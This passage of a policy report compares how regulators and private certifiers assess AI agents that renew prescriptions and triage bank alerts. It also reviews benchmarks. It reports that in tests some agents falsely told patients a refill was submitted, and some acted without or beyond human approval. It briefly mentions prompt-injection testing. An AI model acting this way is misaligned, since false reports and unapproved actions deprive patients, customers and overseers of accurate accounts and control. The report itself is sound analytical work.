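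Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The renewal agent could still fall outside this policy if it proposes only renewal, because a doctor who receives a renewal request might reasonably renew the drug, lower the dose or order a blood test first.

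The freer agent fails the third and fourth conditions because no professional sees its recommendation before the prescription goes out. On a plain reading of the Act, it is a device. The FDA can still choose not to enforce the rules, as it has signalled for Utah's pilot, so the agent with less human review may reach patients without the evidence the Act would normally require.

The evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's risk. For many moderate-risk devices, the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. A renewal agent would probably have no close predecessor, so De Novo is the most likely route. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set "special controls", such as particular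 performance tests, that later products of the same type must also meet. These could serve as minimum standards, but the Act sets no maximum rate of unsafe renewals.

### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for recommendations that a doctor can check. Software that judges whether a renewal suits a patient is probably a device, while software that only stores or transmits a prescription is not. The regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The renewal agent's class could therefore depend on which drugs it can renew, since wrongly renewing a heart-rhythm drug can cause death.

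A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must examine products in class IIa and above before sale. The maker must supply a clinical evaluation, which assesses the clinical data on the product's safety and performance, and must keep collecting data after sale.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, so the renewal agent would ordinarily qualify. In finance, the Act lists as high-risk systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not list triage of money-laundering alerts, so neither version of the alert agent would ordinarily be high-risk, though this could change if the bank also used the agent's findings to decide who gets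 a loan.

Omnibus amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties:

| Use | Duties apply from | Who checks that the system conforms |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists itself, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | For credit scoring, the provider |
| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 | For the renewal agent, a notified body |

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to this oversight and monitor how the system operates. These duties cover much of what an assessor would want to see, but the Act requires an "appropriate"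 level of accuracy without specifying a figure.

Of the two rows, credit scoring has the weaker check. A provider that checks its own credit-scoring system is making a self-declaration, even though it must follow a legal procedure. The renewal agent would face an outside examination, but the date could still change or the duties could be reduced. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

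### American model-risk guidance leaves agents out

American banks have long validated the statistical models behind their loans and fraud alerts. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the guidance on how to do so. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, describes good practice for models that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates.

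A bank that follows the guidance normally validates a model before first use, with more rigour for models that matter more. Validation mainly involves checking whether the design and assumptions are sound and comparing the model's outputs with what later happened. Experts with enough independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model, and the bank should keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

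Much of this would suit the alert agent, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 can therefore cover only part of a process. If a statistical model scores transactions and raises alerts, and an LLM agent decides which alerts to close, the guidance covers the model but not the agent, even though a mistake by the agent can end the investigation. The agencies still expect the bank to determine suitable controls for the agent through its own risk management.

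The agencies also withdrew the guidance closest to the alert agent's work. According to the law firm Orrick's note *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the withdrawn documents include a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance and the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. Banks must also comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires them to report suspicious transactions and have their anti-money-laundering programmes independently tested. The testing requirement applies to the programme as a whole, so a bank could meet it without measuring how often an individual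 agent wrongly closes an alert.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The agencies meant the exclusion to be provisional. In April, the OCC (2026) announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By October, examiners from all three agencies were asking banks about agents directly, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. They asked what limits banks put on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down.

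On 4 November the OCC published a framework for such questions and announced it in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, which also covers systems that do not surpass people. The framework has 16 components, including permitted use, human control, testing and independent challenge (OCC, 2026).

The OCC's framework also has four illustrative risk tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 1 is the most critical and covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Tier 4 is the lowest and covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated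 Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

These tiers measure risk, so they match neither of the two scales that a tiered certificate needs. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that examiners may weigh autonomy together with an action's consequences and reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and how well the bank can explain the output. Under these definitions, even the cautious alert agent would rank above Tier 4 because it reads customer data, and the freer one would probably rank higher. The numbering also runs opposite to that of Hsu and colleagues, whose T1 is near the bottom of their scale.

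The framework is more specific than SR 26-2 about what can go wrong with an agent. Greenberg Traurig notes that examiners may ask whether a reviewer has the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an action, since someone who approves many actions may not really be overseeing them. Examiners may also look for kill switches, minimal permissions and a plan for compensating customers. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its vendor changes the model. All of these would belong in a certificate for the alert agent.

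Yet the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It attaches no fixed controls to a tier, so a Tier 1 label does not require any particular kind of evidence. It also covers only institutions the OCC supervises, so a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC could run the same alert agent outside the framework.

### Singapore's check before each action

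The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with banks and technology companies on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published in July 2026. SAFR would check each decision an agent makes before it is executed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components that work together on a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

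Suppose the freer alert agent wants to close an alert. The first component checks that the request comes from a registered agent. The second, a repository of controls, supplies the rules that apply, which might forbid closing any alert that involves a sanctioned company. The third, called the disposition engine, compares the proposed closure with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes:

- deny the action
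- escalate it to a person
- execute it automatically
- observe, which Fintech News Singapore explains as letting the action proceed while flagging it for monitoring

The fourth component records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install these checks either by having the agent produce a record before each proposed action or by having a gateway intercept the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway looks safer for an agent that might fail to declare an action, provided that all the agent's calls pass through it.

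With SAFR, software would enforce a certificate's lists of permitted and prohibited actions every time. SAFR gives much weaker evidence that a permitted action is right. If the alert agent misreads a transaction history and proposes to close a case, the engine could approve the closure and log it accurately as long as it breaks none of the bank's rules. The agent also supplies the explanation for its proposed action, which may contain the same mistake.

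Firms including Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and Manulife contributed examples from areas such as payments and the review of advisory documents. These examples show that companies can fit the checks to their own systems. Showing that the checks prevent harm would require comparing error rates with and without them.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future guidance. MAS sets out its expectations in separate guidelines on AI risk, issued on 7 October 2026, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the first part takes effect on 7 October 2027 and the rest a year later.

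By the first date, firms need an inventory of their AI systems and a way to assess each system's risks, including how much autonomy it has. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the second phase covers rigorous testing, monitoring and human control. A bank could therefore have to list its alert agent a year before it has to meet the testing expectations. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

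The authority's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, has come close to endorsing the idea behind tiered certification. In a speech on 19 November 2026, he said that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger assurance and controls, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. MAS will develop a "know your agent" protocol so that a bank can find out whom a customer's agent represents, what it may do and how reliable it is. The protocol will need evidence of reliability, and a certificate would be one way to supply it.

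### Approving a product and examining a firm

The two approaches supply different parts of a tiered certificate:

| Part of the certificate | Product approval in health | Supervision of financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | The intended use, users and patients | The purpose and limits that the firm sets |
| Autonomy tier | No separate scale, though autonomy can decide whether software is a device | A factor in the risk assessment |
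| Evidence of correct output | The maker supplies it before sale | The firm chooses the tests, and examiners may question them |
| Independent assessment | The FDA or a notified body reviews the evidence | Examiners review the firm's controls and may never test the agent |
| Floors | Possible for each type of device | No fixed thresholds for agents |
| The agent as installed | Mostly the hospital's responsibility | The main subject |
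| Changes | Significant ones need a new review, unless a pre-approved plan covers them | The firm manages them, including the vendor's |
| A result that others can use | A public authorisation or a European CE mark | Usually none, because American examination findings are confidential |

Product approval suits a renewal agent that a company sells to many hospitals, because regulators can review the evidence about the drugs and patients once and each hospital can then rely on that review. The review cannot establish whether a hospital has connected the agent to complete records or given its doctors enough time to read the agent's proposals. This gap is wide in the United States because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states. In Europe, the AI Act narrows the gap by giving duties to the organisations that use high-risk systems.

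Examining the firm suits the alert agent because the agent's safety depends heavily on the bank's own data, permissions and staff. Examiners can also ask for approval logs that an outside assessor might struggle to get. However, a clean examination of the bank is little evidence that any one of its hundreds of agents is safe. It also doesn't help a second bank that wants to buy the same agent, because the first bank is not allowed to publish the findings.

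A certificate could combine the two approaches. It would add an examination of each hospital's installation to the renewal agent's product approval. For the alert agent, it would add a test of the agent itself, with results the bank could show to others.

### Why regulators stay flexible, and what critics fear

Banking regulators give several reasons for not specifying the required evidence in advance. The agencies excluded agents from SR 26-2 because the technology is new and changing fast, and rules written for today's agents could be a poor fit for next year's. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, expects other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents.

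The OCC also wants to supervise the risk of each use and avoid penalising a bank merely for choosing a new technology, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The FDIC has asked for comments on how its examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* quotes the agency's concern that banks "may need flexibility to pilot, test, and iteratively improve" new tools. The European Commission justified postponing the high-risk duties partly on the grounds that the technical standards companies would use to meet them were late.

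These arguments against detailed rules for the technology are reasonable, but they are less convincing against a common way of reporting evidence. A regulator could require every bank to report how often its agent wrongly closes an alert, and how the bank measured this, without prescribing the model or the controls.

Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller at the OCC, and colleagues argue that regulators already lacked a shared vocabulary for agents and could not easily compare different banks' deployments, and that SR 26-2 made this worse. If an agent causes serious harm before such a vocabulary exists, they expect a hurried, crude response that would also hold back useful agents. They have an interest in this argument because their own Profile would fill the gap. They also made it before the OCC issued its framework, which gives examiners common terms but does not require banks to describe or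 test their agents in the same way.

American Banker (2026) also complains that the April guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The increase covers all kinds of generative AI and probably starts from a very small number, so it provides little evidence of how often banks' agents fail. The insurance gap is more relevant, because a bank that chooses its own tests may also have to bear the full cost if they prove inadequate.

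Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the three agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her main concern is cyberattacks, but the objection also applies to the alert agent, because the OCC's framework relies on examiners' judgement where a certificate would have fixed requirements. An examiner may find that analysts approve every recommendation within seconds, but the finding protects customers only if the examiner can make the bank change its practice.

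## Documents and audits: what existing certificates examine

Hospitals, banks and vendors can already apply to private bodies for certificates that cover AI. Some of these bodies assess how an organisation governs all its AI, and others assess a particular agent. Much of their evidence comes from documents, settings and interviews. This evidence can show that an agent has an owner, a policy and certain controls, but not how often the agent makes mistakes.

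### Certificates for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. To certify an organisation, an assessor checks that it has an AI policy, has named the people responsible, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. If a hospital uses the renewal agent, the assessor might read the hospital's risk assessment, ask who approved it and check whether the hospital dealt with the risks listed. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and a hospital can earn the certificate without anyone testing the agent's decisions.

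The Joint Commission (2026), a non-profit that accredits most American health systems, launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification on 1 June. The voluntary standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, transparency, and training. According to DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), assessors may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses, and for a way to inform patients and obtain their consent. The Joint Commission says it does not validate or certify individual AI products.

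Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, received the first certificate in July. Its chief digital and information officer, Joel Klein, described the review in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. The surveyors chose whom to interview and selected tools to assess from an inventory. They examined how the health system evaluated its tools and scored them for risk, and how it protected patient data. Klein said the health system's contracts prevent vendors from using patient data for their own benefit unless they can show that sharing it would improve care.

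The certification took three weeks, but Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification* reports that the health system had spent several years building its review process with help from its consultant, BENZAIT. Before the survey, BENZAIT brought the procedures into line with the new standards and assembled evidence for each one. The changes included a separate review process for agents. This work probably improved the health system's AI governance, but some procedures were so new that the surveyors could have seen little of how staff follow them.

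URAC, another American accreditor of health organisations, also has an AI programme. In *Under the Microscope*, an accredited firm's account of the programme, Gaikwad (2026) describes its subject as the governance of AI in healthcare workflows and decisions. The programme is therefore closer to the Joint Commission's certification than to a test of the renewal agent.

### Certificates for a particular agent

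AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. It has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026), one of its auditors, says that the auditor reviews an agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, says that AIUC repeats its tests every quarter.

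The certificate covers whichever agent the applicant submits. KPMG (2026), for example, obtained one for aIQ Capture, a product it developed, after more than 900 technical tests. These included tests for invented facts and for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop AIUC-1, organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest ones.

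Letting vendors choose the scope can mislead buyers. The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data flows and context the audit includes. He advises buyers to check which model versions and tools the auditor examined. If a bank connects a vendor's certified alert agent to its own case system, the certificate may not cover that connection.

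In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's long-established framework for reports on a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A buyer would learn about the agent and about the vendor's general controls, such as who can access its servers. The partners claim that the certification is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Neither framework measures how many alerts an agent wrongly closes at a particular bank.

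TrustX comes closer to assessing a deployment. The Responsible AI Institute (2026), a non-profit, launched TrustX Health in the United Kingdom in December 2025 with partners including the University of Cambridge and The King's Fund. TrustX for Finance, launched in June 2026, places systems in risk tiers according to their autonomy, their authority to make decisions, what they can execute, how long they keep running and how much of the firm they can reach. Banks can then test an agent against its limits and approval thresholds in a sandbox separate from their live systems.

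TrustX for Finance is the closest of these schemes to tiered certification, and it sensibly considers authority and reach as well as autonomy. However, it mainly produces evidence for a bank's own approval process, for outside assessors and for regulators. At its launch, the institute had support from executives at U.S. Bank and NatWest but presented no results from tested agents. Banks also lead the working group, so the firms that need to pass will help write the criteria.

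The Cloud Security Alliance has a draft certification scheme for agents, but a bank cannot rely on a certificate until the requirements are final.

| Scheme | What it covers | Main evidence | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Policies, roles, risk assessments, internal reviews | A certification body |
| Joint Commission | A hospital or health system | Policies, tool inventory, risk scores, interviews | Joint Commission surveyors |
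| URAC | An organisation | Governance of AI in workflows and decisions | URAC |
| AIUC-1 | The agent that the applicant chooses, often a product | Code, settings, logs and simulated attacks | An auditor and AIUC |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A vendor's controls and its chosen agent | Evidence for both frameworks | An accounting firm for SOC 2; an auditor and AIUC for AIUC-1 |
| TrustX for Finance | An agent that a bank plans to use | Risk tier, controls and sandbox tests | The bank, with evidence for outside reviewers |

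### A policy that says "read-only"

Suppose a bank's policy gives the cautious alert agent read-only access to the case-management system. During installation, an administrator adds the agent's account to a group that can save drafts. Nobody notices that members of that group can also close cases.

An assessor who reads only the policy will conclude that the agent cannot close a case. Interviewing the manager responsible for the agent may not correct this, because the manager believes the policy too. The logs are better evidence, but they record only what the agent has done. If it has never tried to close a case, the assessor still won't know whether it could.

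To find the mistake, the assessor has to look up the account's permissions in the live system, including those it inherits from groups, and check whether the agent can use any other account. The most direct test is to try to close a dummy case with the agent's own credential and see whether the system blocks the attempt. If the bank allows this only in a test copy, the result may be wrong for the live system, where the account's permissions could differ. TrustX's sandbox tests have the same limitation.

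Whether an existing certificate would reveal the mistake depends on its scope. An AIUC-1 auditor who reviews the bank's production settings could find it. But if the certificate covers the vendor's product, the auditor may examine that product months before the bank's administrator creates the account. An ISO/IEC 42001 assessor would find the mistake only if they happened to select this agent and examined more than its paperwork.

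The policy is still useful, because without it the assessor would not know that permission to close cases was a mistake. Documents also establish who must correct the permission and who can switch the agent off. For the renewal agent, they would list the permitted drugs and name the doctor responsible for the list, which the assessor could compare with the one in the software.

### Why a good file does not show a low error rate

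Two hospitals could have the same policies, training and approval steps for an agent that proposes prescription renewals, yet have very different error rates. One hospital's agent might propose an unsafe renewal once in every 50 requests, perhaps because the hospital's medication records are often out of date, while the other's does so once in every 5,000. An assessor could find both hospitals' documents complete and give them the same certificate.

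Incident reports reduce this problem only slightly. The Joint Commission requires a process for monitoring quality and for voluntarily reporting AI-related safety events, according to TechTarget. But staff can report only the errors they recognise, and they may not report all of those. Suppose the first hospital records three unsafe proposals among 10,000 requests. If the agent makes one error in every 50 requests, it would have made about 200. A hospital with attentive staff could therefore look worse than one where nobody checks.

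AIUC-1 goes beyond documents because AIUC runs the agent. Its adversarial tests can show, for instance, whether a hidden instruction in a patient's message makes the renewal agent ignore its drug list. Most renewal requests contain no attack, though, and an agent that resists every attack may still overlook a kidney test. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells security testing, notes that the library of more than 5,000 scenarios includes many variants of the same attack, and that their fit with the agent's tools and permissions matters more than their number.

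The amount of testing also varies within the standard. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some controls on safety and on effects on society, where assessors have to rely on judgement. Mindgard says that the safety domain requires adversarial testing. Both can be right if some safety controls require testing and others can be met with documentation, so a buyer would have to ask which ones AIUC tested.

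Documents and verified settings could support the claim that an agent cannot act alone. For an agent that can only read or suggest, at T0 on the scale of Hsu and colleagues, this is much of the safety argument, although a bad suggestion can still mislead someone. At T2, they can show that an approval step exists. At T3, a hospital or bank would also need evidence that the agent settles cases correctly. Missing documents can still block certification at any tier, since an agent with no owner or no stated limits should not be running.

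### When the certifier also arranges the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step.

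The conflict is clearest when an agent does badly, because AIUC may lose both a certification customer and an insurance customer if it fails the agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's description of the process, AIUC's staff also look for gaps in the applicant's evidence and help to fix them before testing the agent, so they are partly judging their own advice.

AIUC's founders reply that they would suffer directly if certified agents caused losses. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk and that insurers can often make companies take particular precautions. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview by Orrick, a law firm that helped develop the standard, he presents the certificate and the insurance as two ways to give an agent's customers confidence. This exposure to losses distinguishes AIUC from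 the rating agencies, which did not have to pay investors when a highly rated bond defaulted.

How much AIUC would lose is less clear. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner pays the claims, while AIUC sets the price and earns a commission, part of which may depend on losses. If so, a large claim would reduce AIUC's income somewhat, but the partner would bear most of the loss. The partner would then have a strong reason to watch AIUC's standards, though only from outside the company.

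The reply is also weak for the two example agents. Liability insurance pays when someone makes a claim, and neither a launderer whose case was closed nor a patient left on an outdated drug is likely to make one. An insurer can also cover a risky agent profitably by charging more. Insurance losses therefore give AIUC a reason to predict claims accurately, but not necessarily to fail unsafe agents. If a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC faces no insurance claims for that agent.

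Auditors have conflicts of interest too. The vendor chooses its auditor, and Zeltser notes that firms competing for repeat business have damaged the credibility of SOC reports by promising fast and easy audits. An auditor can also be its client's customer. Schellman audited the agents of Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for audit firms. A few months earlier, CPAmerica (2026), an association of accounting firms, had listed Schellman among the firms that use Fieldguide's platform. A bank that relies on the certificate would want to know about this relationship, although it is not evidence of a lax audit.

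### Independence rules for a higher tier

Accountants and ISO certifiers already work under rules that an agent scheme could borrow. The Journal of Accountancy describes a licensing system that requires accountants to be independent "in fact and appearance", so even a relationship that only looks compromising matters. Under the AICPA's peer review programme, accountants examine other firms' SOC 2 work. According to Sensiba, ANAB, an outside accreditation body, has approved ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers since September 2024.

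AIUC approves its own auditors. Before giving Sensiba full accreditation, it observed the firm auditing Cresta, a company that makes customer-service agents. Watching a real audit is a good way to judge competence, but an auditor that depends on AIUC for its accreditation may hesitate to criticise AIUC's tests. The partnership with the AICPA is a step towards applying the accountants' rules, but Sensiba's announcement two weeks later still described AIUC as both the tester and the accrediting body.

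A certificate that allowed an agent to act without approval at the time would need stricter rules:

- The body that tests the agent or issues the certificate sells no insurance for it and gives no paid advice on how to pass.
- An outside body accredits the assessors, and other assessors regularly check their work.
- The assessor's fee does not depend on the result, and the certificate discloses any other business between the assessor and the applicant.
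- The assessor chooses the test cases and can inspect the live installation, including its credentials and logs.
- The applicant discloses failed and abandoned assessments, so that it cannot quietly try one assessor after another.

These rules follow from the conflicts above, and no existing scheme for agents has adopted all of them. At T2, disclosing the conflicts might be enough if analysts or doctors actually examine every outcome. At T3, the certificate replaces some of that checking, so a lenient assessor could do more harm.

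The rules would make assessments slower and more expensive, especially at first, when few people know how to test agents. Insurers could still help pay for assessments. They could require a certificate from a separate body, share claims data with that body and charge less for agents that pass. This would keep the financial incentive that Kvist describes without letting an agent's own insurer decide whether it passes.

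## Benchmarks and simulated tests: why scores may not hold in use

An assessor with no conflict of interest still needs a way to measure how often an agent is right. The cheapest way is a benchmark, a collection of tasks with rules for scoring the results. A benchmark for agents supplies a simulated workplace with tools, so the assessor can score what the agent does as well as what it writes. But a certificate is a claim about one deployment, and the score supports that claim only if it transfers, meaning that the result also holds in the hospital or bank that uses the agent.

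### A health benchmark with a refill tool

*MedAgentBench* (2025), an early medical benchmark, has 300 clinician-written tasks set in a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles. According to *ClinEnv* (2026), an agent succeeds if its actions leave the database in the right state. The original results cover 12 models that newer ones have long since replaced.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on work closer to the renewal agent's. An LLM plays a patient with an invented medical record, a reason for getting in touch and a personality, such as anxious or terse. The agent sees the record but has to ask why the patient got in touch. It has 15 tools, including one that requests a refill. Two other LLMs then read the conversation and the log of tool calls, and score the agent from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, with 3 as a pass.

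The Amazon group ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 4.25. It passed on clinical safety in 98 percent of conversations but on triage in only 88 percent. Triage here means asking enough questions to judge how urgent the case is. The weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, passed on safety in 56 percent and on triage in 32 percent. It also often told patients that it had submitted a refill when it had not used the tool to do so.

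Models handled obvious emergencies well, but when a patient with a complicated history made a routine request, such as a refill, they often processed it without asking any clinical questions. This is the most worrying result for the renewal agent, since nearly all its work looks routine.

The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score on a dimension and wᵢ its weight. Safety has the largest weight, 2.0 out of a total of 8.3. Even so, a conversation with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would score 4.04, which is not far below the best model's average. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that the average is not a safety gate, so a certifier would need a separate floor for safety.

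The scores also depend on the judges. Eight clinicians rated 75 of the conversations, and their average was within one point of the LLM judges' score in 79 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the dimension. One point can separate a pass from a fail. On safety, the LLM judges scored the agents almost a full point lower than the clinicians did. Scoring too low is a safer error than scoring too high, but the gap means that a 98 percent pass rate partly reflects how the judges score.

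### A banking benchmark with approvals

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. Half the tasks gave the agent a single assignment. In the other half, the agent worked with a simulated manager who supplied information, approved payments and changed instructions. Each model attempted every task eight times, and a full pass required meeting every scored requirement.

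| Model | Single assignments: full passes | Passed all 8 attempts | Work with a manager: full passes | Passed all 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 tasks | 42.5% | 5 of 25 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 tasks | 44.0% | 2 of 25 tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 tasks | 36.5% | 1 of 25 tasks |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 tasks | 36.5% | 0 of 25 tasks |

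The columns for all eight attempts matter more to a bank than the average, because a bank needs the agent to get the same kind of case right every day. Benchmarks often report this as pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of its eight attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(8, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. The final figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54 percent, on that task. On single assignments, GPT-6.1 Sol falls from 55 percent for one attempt to 44 percent for two and 32 percent for eight.

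Many failures came after the agent had found the right facts. In one task, the agents charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. Rupawalla also audited nine tasks that required approval. In 41 of the 255 attempts in which an agent acted, the action did not match the approval, and 31 of those actions had no prior approval. An alert agent that behaved like this would violate the central requirement of T2, that a person approve every material action.

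*Bank-World* is a preprint by one author at a company. LLMs helped write the tasks, and the LLMs that graded the attempts were also among those tested. Only four of the 50 tasks are mainly about compliance and control of information, so the results are weak evidence of how well any model would triage money-laundering alerts.

### Simulated patients and real ones

An LLM that plays a patient usually describes its symptoms clearly and answers the question it was asked. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference this makes. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave them medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different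 LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with simulated patients.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
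| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often did not include it in their answer.

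The simulated patients scored higher than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did in it. An assessor therefore could not correct the simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount.

The study used 2024 models that had no access to records and advised people who were pretending to be ill. The renewal agent asks its own questions and already knows which drug the patient takes, so these percentages do not estimate its error rate. But it still depends on patients to mention a fainting spell or a possible pregnancy, and the study is a strong reason not to accept simulated patients as a substitute for real ones.

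Better simulations can reveal part of the problem. In the tests by Vatanparvar and colleagues, all the agents triaged less well when the simulated patient was terse, stoic or sceptical. In other benchmarks, such as *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), the patient's replies are scripted in advance and cannot react to the agent. Simulated colleagues can mislead too. In one *Bank-World* task, the agent had to ask how much money a customer wanted to keep for payroll. It guessed instead, and the simulated manager, who was supposed to pass on the customer's wishes only when asked, told it to leave the payment as it was. The grading rules still failed the agent, but a benchmark that relied on the manager's reaction would have passed it.

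### Answers that depend on the wording

Medical exam questions offer a list of possible answers, and a model can sometimes pick the right one from familiar patterns without working through the case. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) tested for this by taking 68 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A model that had reasoned its way to the diagnosis should choose the new option, because the diagnosis is no longer listed. All six models did worse. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the most robust model and about 38 for the least robust.

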